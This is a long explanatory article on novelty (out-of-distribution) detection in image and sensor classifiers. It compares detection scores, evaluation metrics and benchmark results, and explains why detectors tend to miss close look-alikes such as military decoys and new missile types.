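# Why novelty detectors miss look-alikes: near-distribution inputs, military decoys, spoofed signatures and new missile types

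## How does a detector decide that an input is unfamiliar?

Novelty detection means recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. A classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed list to sensor data, such as a photograph, a radar image or a stretch of radio signal. Machine-learning researchers mostly call the task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input from the training classes is in-distribution (ID), and an input from any other class is OOD. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey, dates the name to 2017 and places the task beside closely related fields such as anomaly detection and open set recognition. Its everyday example is a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it instead of naming a dish.

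Novelty detectors usually catch inputs that look nothing like the training classes, but they often miss new ones that closely resemble them. This is a problem for military sensors because engineers build decoys to resemble real targets and often base a new missile's shape and flight behaviour on an older one.

The need for a separate detector comes from the last step of an ordinary classifier. A neural network turns an input $x$ into one number $z_c$ for each known class $c$, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

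$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{z_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities always sum to 1 over the $C$ known classes, which leaves no probability for "something else". Suppose the classes are tank, truck and missile launcher, and their logits are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax then gives tank about 94%. Logits of 2, −1 and −2 are weaker evidence for all three classes, but softmax still gives tank about 94% because it depends only on the differences between logits.

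*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) showed a network labelling an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark and a picture of rocks as a baseball. Radio receivers have the same problem. According to *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021), a softmax classifier given a signal from an unknown transmitter will either assign it to one known device with high confidence or give every known device a low probability. Bendale and Boult argue that adding an "other" class does not fully solve the problem, because engineers can fill it with distractors they know about but not with examples of every possible unknown.

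A novelty detector leaves the class list alone and adds a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. In the form that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, use for their public benchmark suite, the rule is

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}\text{novel} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda\\ \text{known} & \text{if } S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

so a higher score means a less familiar input. (Many papers flip the sign, which changes nothing of substance.) When the detector flags an input, the system can call a human, move to a safe state or decline to give a label, as Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, list the options.

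Engineers typically set the threshold $\lambda$ using known data alone, so that the detector accepts a high share of it, commonly 95%. The false-alarm rate is then 5% as long as conditions stay the same, but the miss rate depends on which unfamiliar inputs the detector encounters.

### Three scores

The simplest score uses the softmax output itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the probability of the winning class, the maximum softmax probability, as a sign of familiarity. Written as an unfamiliarity score it is

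$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)$$

An unfamiliar input is expected to match no class well, so the classifier should spread its probability more evenly and give the top class a lower share. That share is a poor guide on its own. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received 91% probability on average. Real digits tended to score even higher, and a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. The score is therefore useful only for comparison, and the threshold has to be set relative to the scores of known inputs.

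The method is still in use ten years later. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *COOkeD* as a widely used baseline. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize the whole family of methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, but acknowledge that this one remains highly competitive. It measures doubt between known labels, so Bendale and Boult describe a threshold on it as a way to reject uncertain predictions, which is not quite the same as rejecting unknown classes.

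Mahalanobis distance works one step earlier in the network. Before computing logits, a network condenses the input into a list of numbers called features, $\phi(x)$, of which there may be a thousand or so. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed from the training data the average feature list $\mu_c$ of each class. They also computed one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, which records how far the features usually stray from their class averages and which of them stray together. The score is the distance to the closest class average, measured in units of that ordinary spread:

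$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 3 units and 1 unit around their class averages. An input 3 units from the average in the first feature scores 1, but an input 3 units from the average in the second scores 9, because known inputs almost never differ that much from the average in the second feature.

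The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justified this by showing that a classifier built from such clouds produces the same kind of probabilities as softmax, so the features of a softmax network might follow this pattern. But Müller and Hein found that the features of SwinV2-B, a strong image network, have much heavier tails than the assumption allows. They then tested the detector on NINCO, a hand-checked set of photographs from outside the network's thousand categories. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, it also accepted 58.2% of the novel ones. On another network, which was slightly less accurate as a classifier but had features closer to Gaussian, the same method accepted 31.3% of them. Müller and Hein propose rescaling every feature list to length 1 before computing anything,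 and they report that this consistently improves detection across 44 networks.

Distance to the nearest training examples drops the assumption about shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the rescaled features of the training images, $z=\phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, sort them by distance from the new input, and read off the distance to the $k$-th closest, $z_{(k)}$:

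$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert z(x)-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

One nearest-neighbour detector used $k=50$ for a training set of 50,000 images, so it scored each input by its distance to the 50th-nearest training image in feature space. Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first keeps one odd or mislabelled training image from making everything around it look familiar. The advantage over class averages is clearest when a class forms two clumps, such as front and side views of a tank. The average may then fall in the empty space between the clumps, so an input landing there looks typical although no training image resembles it. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this error because it measures distance to actual training images. The detector has to store the training features, but fast search software keeps the delay to milliseconds.

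Sun and colleagues compared all three scores on the same small network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The table gives the percentage of novel images that each detector accepted as known when its threshold was set to accept 95% of known images, so lower is better.

| Score | Street-view house numbers | Photographs of scenes | Average over five novel sets |
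|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.7 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.0 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

Mahalanobis distance is the best of the three scores on images of house numbers and the worst on images of scenes. Choosing a score therefore means guessing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive, and the operator rarely has a basis for that guess.

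### New classes and changed conditions

In the standard set-up, a detector should flag inputs from classes absent from training but pass known classes seen under changed conditions. Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. If it receives a photograph of an aeroplane, as in an example from Li and colleagues, neither label can be right, so the detector should flag it. Researchers call the arrival of a new class a semantic shift. If the classifier receives a blurry photograph of a dog, the right answer is still "dog", so the detector should pass it. Researchers call a change in conditions, such as blur, darkness or an unusual style, a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so an input can move along either or both.

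Suppose a classifier for synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image by combining echoes collected along the sensor's path, was trained on three types of tank and two of truck. One of those tanks seen from a new angle, or under camouflage netting, is a covariate shift. A fourth type of tank is a semantic shift, and so is an inflatable decoy. The detector should pass the netted tank and flag the decoy, but the tank may look less like the training images than the decoy does. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that detectors built on ordinary classifiers have difficulty separating known classes under changed conditions from new classes.

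Novel classes also differ in how close they are to the known ones. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is near-OOD and an aeroplane is far-OOD. For the radar classifier, the fourth tank is near and a fishing boat is far. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) explains that detection is harder when the new classes are closer in meaning to the known ones. Its examples use a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. House numbers are far from these, and the ten CIFAR-10 classes are near.

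Papers differ, however, on where near-OOD ends and far-OOD begins. In *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark suite, near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD sets also differ plainly in style. The 2023 version, by Zhang and colleagues, groups its small-image sets by content. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they found that meaning gave no clear dividing line, so they grouped the novel sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. If a set counts as near because detectors struggle with it, the finding that detectors struggle with near-OOD sets is partly true by construction. The small-image benchmarks avoid this problem because their sets are not grouped by detector performance.

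*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds a category beyond near-OOD, called adjacent OOD, in which known and novel inputs share as many features as possible, for instance the same face with a different expression. The standard near-OOD benchmarks have much less overlap. A good decoy is arguably closer to adjacent OOD than to near-OOD.

### Reading AUROC and FPR95

Published results mostly use two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random novel input as less familiar than a random known one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. FPR95 is an error rate at one particular threshold.

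An idealised case shows how the two relate. Suppose the scores of known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of novel inputs follow a curve of the same width centred on $d$. The difference between one random novel score and one random known score then averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

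$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

A threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of the known inputs. The share of novel inputs that fall below it, and so pass as known, is

$$\text{novel inputs accepted}=\Phi(1.645-d)$$

With the centres 1 standard deviation apart, AUROC is about 76% and the detector accepts about 74% of novel inputs at this threshold. At 2.5 standard deviations, the figures are about 96% and 20%. AUROC is therefore not the share of novel inputs the detector catches, which in the first case is only about 26%. An AUROC of 76% counts as "Fair" on a rough verbal scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed but called debatable. Holding both false alarms and misses to 5% would require centres 3.29 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 99%. Real scores do not follow exact bell curves, so these figures are only a rough guide.

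Neither number reflects how rare novelties are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If 10 of 1,000 objects are novel, the better of the two detectors above, with the curves 2.5 standard deviations apart, catches about 8 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 known objects, so roughly six in seven alarms are false.

Swapping which group is labeled "positive" and reversing the sign of every score leaves AUROC unchanged, because the scores still separate the groups equally well. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does depend on which group is positive, and papers differ on this. Lee and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and the first version of OpenOOD count known inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of novel inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones, as in the bell-curve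 example. OpenOOD v1.5 counts novel inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of novel ones.

The two versions of FPR95 give the same figure, by symmetry, when the two curves have equal width, so the difference is easy to overlook. If the centres stay 2.5 standard deviations apart but the novel scores spread twice as widely as the known ones, FPR95 is about 33% with known inputs as positive and about 79% with novel inputs as positive. The detector and the data are the same in both cases, and AUROC is 87% either way.

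An operator can find the threshold that accepts 95% of known objects using only recordings of those objects. Finding one that catches 95% of novel objects requires a representative sample of them, and nobody has such a sample of decoys and missiles that an adversary has not yet revealed.

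## How much worse are detectors at close novelties than at distant ones?

In the ImageNet tests of OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark suite by Zhang and colleagues, one of the best detectors of 2023 ranked a distant novelty as less familiar than a known image about 96% of the time, and a close novelty 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These figures probably overstate the difference, because many of the close "novelties" actually show known classes, and because Zhang and colleagues chose which ImageNet test sets to call near based on where detectors did badly. A clear gap remains after allowing for both problems, although its size varies a lot between detectors and datasets.

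### The test sets

Yang and colleagues built the first version of OpenOOD in 2022 because published results were hard to compare. Some researchers reported scores only on test sets where their method did well, and groups prepared their images differently. Some older benchmarks had become so easy that scores exceeded 99%. Yang and colleagues put 35 methods into one codebase with nine benchmarks, including one from the related task of finding defects in factory products. The 2023 version covers 40 methods and pairs known classes with novel ones as follows.

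| Known classes | Near novelties | Far novelties |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures, photographs of scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four sets |
| ImageNet-1K, or 200 of its classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard, the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, has 49,000 images in 980 categories, drawn from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 categories. NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") has 5,879 images in 64 categories. Among the distant sets, iNaturalist contains photographs of plants, Textures contains images of surfaces and patterns, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that human labellers judged to lie outside the known categories.

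Some methods need novel examples for training, and many have a setting to tune. If those examples belong to the same classes as the test novelties, the test becomes an ordinary classification problem with an extra class. The 2022 version had this flaw because its novel training images shared classes with the test images. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep separate classes for training, tuning and testing. They supply no novel training images for the full ImageNet benchmark because they found it hard to collect images that do not overlap with the test sets.

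Using different classes for fitting and testing may not be enough if the images come from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors to novel images, first including other images from the test collection and then leaving that whole collection out. A linear rule fitted to the network's features had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Its average AUROC on ImageNet fell from 98.9% to 91.7% when the test collection was left out. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of rule fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, which is worse than the 80.8% they got from a score with no fitting.

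Researchers using OpenOOD usually choose only a single constant on its validation set. Lee and Kang found no such inflation with this practice, so the problem probably does not distort most of the results below. It could matter more for a military detector fitted to a library of captured decoys, which might learn features specific to one manufacturer's decoys and miss those made by another, but Lee and Kang tested only photographs.

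### Results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues ran the detectors in the next table on ResNet-50, a widely used image network that labels 76% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over the test sets in each group.

| Detector | Near | Far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.02 | 85.23 | 9.21 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.44 | 74.25 | 18.81 |
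| Nearest neighbours | 71.10 | 90.18 | 19.08 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 | 16.29 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 | 20.60 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 17.57 |

ReAct caps unusually strong activations (the signals inside the network) before computing its score. ASH deletes a large share of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an input's features lie from the main directions of the training features.

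All six detectors do worse on the near group, where Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing. ASH does best on both groups. If ASH's scores followed the idealised bell curves used earlier to explain AUROC, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images would also accept about one in five far novelties and about seven in ten near ones.

Softmax probability has the smallest difference between near and far scores mainly because it is mediocre at far novelties, which is where the newer methods improved on it. ASH gained 10.5 points over softmax on the far group but only 2.2 on the near group. It removed about 71% of softmax's misrankings on far novelties and about 9% on near ones. ViM gained more than 7 points over softmax on far novelties but did worse than softmax on near ones. Across many methods, Zhang and colleagues found that near and far scores tend to rise together, but that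 progress on near novelties was slower. They suggest this is partly because earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets.

These are 2023 results. The latest announcement on the project's leaderboard page, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), is from June of that year, so newer scores have to come from elsewhere. HyperAI, a site that collects published results, lists two later methods, both on ResNet-50, in its tables *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood* and *Out Of Distribution Detection On Far Ood*. SCALE, which needs no retraining, reaches 81.36% on near novelties and 96.53% on far ones. ISH, which changes how the network trains, reaches 84.01% and 96.79%.

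SCALE makes about 15% fewer errors than ASH on near-OOD inputs and about 19% fewer on far-OOD inputs. For ISH, the reductions are about 27% on near-OOD inputs and 25% on far-OOD inputs. By this measure, near-OOD detection no longer seems to be falling further behind far-OOD detection, but a difference of 13 to 15 points remains.

The best detector also changes with the data. ASH leads the table above, but on CIFAR-10 it scores 75.27% on near novelties, while the nearest-neighbour method scores 90.64%. On ImageNet's near group, the nearest-neighbour method does worse than plain softmax probability. These rankings are therefore poor guidance for choosing a detector for radar images.

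### Known objects in the novel sets

The near average for ImageNet combines two test sets with very different scores. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), ASH scores about 83% on NINCO and 73% on SSB-hard, compared with 93% to 97% on the three far sets. If NINCO were the only near set, the gap between near and far would be about 12 points instead of 17.

Detectors score lower on SSB-hard partly because many of its images are not novel. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the most common test sets for ImageNet. Excluding unclear cases, they found objects from the known categories in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images. The figures for the far sets were 25.6% for Textures, 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants. For Species, another popular set, the figure was 57%. The 2022 version of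 OpenOOD used a subset of Species as a novel set for ImageNet, and Yang and colleagues described it as carefully curated to exclude known classes.

Sometimes the labels overlap. One collection of scenes has a class called "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has one called "hay". In other cases a photograph in a novel class also shows a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife, or a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

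A detector that accepts the zebra photograph as known is right, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Such errors lower scores overall, and they penalise better detectors most because those are more likely to identify the known object. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network identified oranges in the background and accepted the image, which counted as a mistake. A weaker network labelled the same image "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was below the threshold, so it rejected the image and was scored as correct.

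Contamination had a large effect on published scores. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector supposedly accepted by mistake contained known objects. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample, the share of novel images accepted fell by about 26 percentage points for softmax probability and by 33 for Mahalanobis distance. Contamination had therefore also hidden part of the difference between the two detectors. It may have affected the far group as well. According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), softmax probability on ResNet-50 has its lowest far-OOD score, 82%, on Textures, the most contaminated of the three far sets.

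Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO to avoid this problem. They began with candidate classes, mostly living species but also some foods, places and everyday objects, and checked their definitions against those of the known categories. They accepted the northern elephant seal, which lacks a sea lion's ears and has other biological differences, but rejected the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet's "orangutan" label could cover it. The three researchers then inspected every image themselves, using a network's top five predictions as a reminder of which known classes to look for. They discarded doubtful images and any that showed even part of a known object.

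Removing the contamination raises scores, but some of the remaining classes are still very hard to detect. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. The detector accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of those of donuts, which networks confuse with bagels.

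The fur seal photographs contain enough information to distinguish the animals from sea lions. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of them correctly and only 6% as sea lions. The detector's difficulty therefore comes at least partly from what the network learned and how the score uses it.

### Is the gap built into the benchmark?

Zhang and colleagues grouped ImageNet's test sets by detector performance, so a lower average on the near group is weak evidence that resemblance makes detection hard. Yang and colleagues had counted iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near in 2022, but both moved to the far group in 2023. Later papers do not always mention that the groups were based on performance. For example, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes OpenOOD's near and far groups only in terms of semantic distance.

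The CIFAR groups are a fairer test because they are based on image content. The near sets show objects, as CIFAR does, while the far sets show digits, textures and scenes. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 |
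| Energy score | 87.58 | 91.21 | 80.91 | 79.77 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 | 89.72 | 58.69 | 69.39 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.80 | 92.20 | 80.15 | 82.92 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 74.98 | 81.70 |

The energy score combines all the logits into one number, and relative Mahalanobis distance adjusts ordinary Mahalanobis distance for how unusual the input is relative to the training data as a whole. On CIFAR-10, all five detectors do worse on near novelties than on distant ones, by 2 to 6 points, compared with 9 to 21 points on ImageNet.

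On CIFAR-100, softmax probability does 2.5 points *better* on near novelties than on far ones, a difference too large to put down to random variation between training runs. The energy score shows a smaller reversal. Both scores use only the logits, whereas the three detectors in the table that also use features do better on far novelties, as expected. Softmax is still almost 8 points worse at near novelties on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and the order reverses because its far-OOD score drops by 13 points.

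Detectors can accept even inputs that are extremely unlike their training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on simple synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a broken or covered camera might produce. On a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1K, both Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every one of these plain images as known. Softmax probability on the same network rejected them all. How strange an image looks to a person evidently doesn't reliably predict whether a detector will flag it.

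Comparing SSB-hard with its easy counterpart tests the effect of resemblance more directly. The Semantic Shift Benchmark separates the two using distances in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree, so the grouping does not depend on detector scores. Because both halves come from ImageNet-21K, a difference in photographic style is less likely to explain the results.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested both halves on a large pretrained network called EVA02-L. For each test set they took the best result from 21 detectors, again with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. On hand-cleaned samples, the detectors accepted 24.0% of the novel images from SSB-hard and 7.3% of those from SSB-easy. These samples are small (208 and 151 images), but sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 17 points. On the full sets the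 difference was only about 3 points (33.1% and 30.0%), but more than half of the SSB-easy images in the Bitterwolf sample contained known objects.

Cleaning also put two of OpenOOD's sets in the expected order, with EVA02-L accepting more of the near set than the far one. On the full sets, it accepted 21.2% of Textures, a far set, and only 16.9% of NINCO, a near one. On the clean part of Textures, it accepted 9.7%.

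Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a new test set from mislabelled images in ImageNet's own validation set. A human check had accepted each image's label, but a later re-annotation could not match the image to any of the 1,000 categories. The team kept the 655 images for which their annotators could agree on a specific class outside the list. One image labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a different kind of fish. Because these images were collected in the same way as the known ones, a detector cannot spot them by differences between collections.

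The next table shows the share of novel images accepted with ResNet-50 at the same 95% setting, again using the best of the 21 detectors for each set. This makes the results look better than an operator could expect, because an operator would have to choose one detector in advance.

| Test set | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | Novel images accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 31.4 |
| Textures | Far | 33.7 |
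| OpenImage-O | Far | 44.9 |
| NINCO | Near | 59.4 |
| SSB-hard | Near | 73.1 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not included | 80.2 |

Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest of the six sets, even though detector scores played no part in choosing its images. The best of eight networks trained or adapted on ImageNet accepted 64.4% of them. With 655 images, sampling error is less than 4 percentage points either way. The set is arguably the nearest thing here to a collection of decoys, since people checking the images had already mistaken every one for a known object. Unlike real decoys, though, these objects were not designed to deceive a sensor.

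### Known classes under changed conditions

In the tests so far, the known images resemble the training images in quality and style. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which kept the same novel images but added known classes under changed conditions to the images the detector should accept. For ImageNet, they added images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, images of known objects in different visual styles, and newly collected photographs of the same categories.

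For most detectors, AUROC on ImageNet's near group fell by more than 10 points. Softmax probability dropped from 76.02% to 60.79% on near novelties and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far ones. MOS, which sorts the known classes into broader groups during training, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Many detectors evidently respond to a change in image quality or style much as they respond to a new class. Researchers still treat the test as hard, including in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026).

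Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept these images. The evaluation in PyTorch-OOD, another software library for comparing detectors, favours detectors that flag known classes under changed conditions. Zhang and colleagues object that a person would not consider an altered picture of a dog to be novel, and that rejecting such images discards labels the classifier may have got right.

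The second argument has limits, because the classifier's accuracy on known images also drops in the full-spectrum test, from 76% to about 54%. Some of the false alarms are therefore probably for images that it would have mislabelled, where a warning is useful even though the object is not new.

A military sensor whose threshold was set on clear recordings will probably give more false alarms when known vehicles appear in fog or under netting. Raising the threshold to reduce these alarms would make the sensor miss more decoys.

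## Why do detectors miss what resembles the known?

A detector attached to a classifier uses only what the classifier computes. Li and colleagues argued at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 that this makes the whole approach misconceived. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and softmax scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label fits. Neither measures the probability that the input comes from another distribution. The scores often rise and fall with that probability, which is why detectors work as well as they do, but they don't always, and look-alikes are likely exceptions.

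### Features the classifier never learned

Training rewards a classifier only for separating its own classes. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. Fur or a face is enough to tell a cat from a truck, so training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they then showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7% for detecting the dogs, barely better than guessing.

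The overlap depends on the features that the classifier uses, so a novel input can overlap with a known class even when people would see no resemblance. A smaller network that was trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with as much confidence as it had for real trucks. Novel inputs that look like a known class to a person usually share more of the classifier's features, which is presumably why they are harder to detect on average. The dependence on these features would also explain the exceptions, such as the plain grey images that some detectors accept as known.

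The three-class network is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on all of ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of known images from those of three novel sets, using labelled examples of both, which no real detector would have. When tested on held-out images, even this "oracle" could not fully separate the harder novel sets from the known images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features.

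That is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. They describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible detector. Still, the same overlap affects every score computed from the same features, which limits how much changing the score can help. Consistent with this, on Rozumnyi and colleagues' set of mislabelled ImageNet photographs, the best of 21 detectors beat the second best by only 2.1 points on ResNet-50 and 2.8 points on a far larger network, DINOv3-7B.

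### Features that cannot be chosen in advance

Sometimes the features do separate known from novel, but the detector gives them too little weight. Suppose a network produces 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 among known inputs, and a decoy differs from the real vehicle by 3 standard deviations in just one of them. A distance score using only that feature has an AUROC of about 97%, but one using all 1,000 has an AUROC of about 56%, because random variation in the other 999 obscures the difference.

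Li and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to known and novel features together. They then kept between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for Mahalanobis distance. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. On the vision transformers, the gain closed nearly all the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

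The improvement depends on having the novel images beforehand, and it does not carry over to other kinds of novelty. On a small vision transformer, using the directions that best detected ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside the thousand known ones, made detection of textures and plants considerably worse. ViM and relative Mahalanobis distance are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only known data, but on the transformers they gave little or no improvement over plain Mahalanobis distance and sometimes did worse.

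In the single-author preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) independently found a similar gap while checking a different detector. Across 19 test settings from seven datasets, a linear classifier given labelled novel examples reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, while no detector fitted only to known data closed the gap. When the novel class was an online discussion group about Mac hardware, the detectors scored 51% to 60% and the linear classifier scored 88%.

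Balachandran calls the work complementary to that of Li and colleagues, and mainly argues that a faulty test can make a detector appear to fail. One document benchmark counted office memos as novel although the network had trained on them, and a detector scored 32.6%, well below chance. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 91.1%. Faulty tests probably don't explain the results on standard benchmarks, however. In an audit of 24 pairs of known and novel datasets, the warning sign appeared only for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that case to real difficulty.

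### Doubt about the label

Softmax probability and other logit-based scores are also poor at separating uncertainty about which known label fits from uncertainty about whether any does. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a mug, all known classes. The classifier should then spread its probability across those labels, even though the image is not novel. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs that several labels fit. Logit-based scores distinguished these from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

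The opposite error is to confidently label something new as something known, as when the car-and-truck network classified dogs as trucks. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of known images, detectors using softmax probability accepted 66.5% of novel images on average across 14 networks and three novel sets.

Some of their other examples are less convincing. The scores did no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found a zebra among them, so some of the confident labels may be correct. In a language test, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data and differs mainly in where its sentences come from. By the usual definition this is a covariate shift, and accepting the examples may be right.

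Many detectors assume that novel inputs lie near the boundaries between known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) measures how far an input's features must move before the classifier changes its label, and treats a short distance as a sign of novelty. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the better version of the method averaged an AUROC of 97.05% over four sets of novel images. When set to accept 95% of known images, it accepted only 0.04% of house-number images as known.

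The assumption is therefore useful for some novelties, but those four sets show digits, textures and scenes, all distant from the known classes. Results vary even on these sets. On CIFAR-10, the same version accepted 60.6% of one set of scenes, while softmax probability accepted 42.5%. Neither result tests look-alikes. A novel object that the classifier confidently takes for a truck probably lies well inside the truck region, where a boundary score would mark it as familiar.

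Another approach measures the uncertainty that comes from limited training data, for instance by training several networks and checking where they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulate, even though just as many classes remain unknown. Li and colleagues tested a Bayesian classifier, which keeps a range of plausible settings for its last layer, on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Its detection performance fell towards that of an ordinary classifier as they added training data. They argue that larger networks, outlier exposure and an added "unknown" class do not remove the underlying mismatch either.

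### Models of the known data

A detector can avoid the classifier altogether by using a generative model, which learns how probable each possible input is under the training distribution. Inputs with a low probability then count as novel. By Bayes' rule, however, the odds that an input is novel depend on two distributions:

$$\frac{P(\text{novel}\mid x)}{P(\text{known}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{novel})}{P(\text{known})}\times\frac{p(x\mid\text{novel})}{p(x\mid\text{known})}$$

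The generative model supplies only the last denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with known readings that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel readings that follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known readings flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A terrible model, centred far below all the data, ranks every higher reading as less probable. Its AUROC is about 92%, the best possible in this case. (If the novel readings were centred on −2 instead, the terrible model would get about 8%.)

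The choice of units can also change which of two readings a detector ranks as more unusual. Converting radar readings from watts to decibels, for example, keeps the same information but changes the probability densities.

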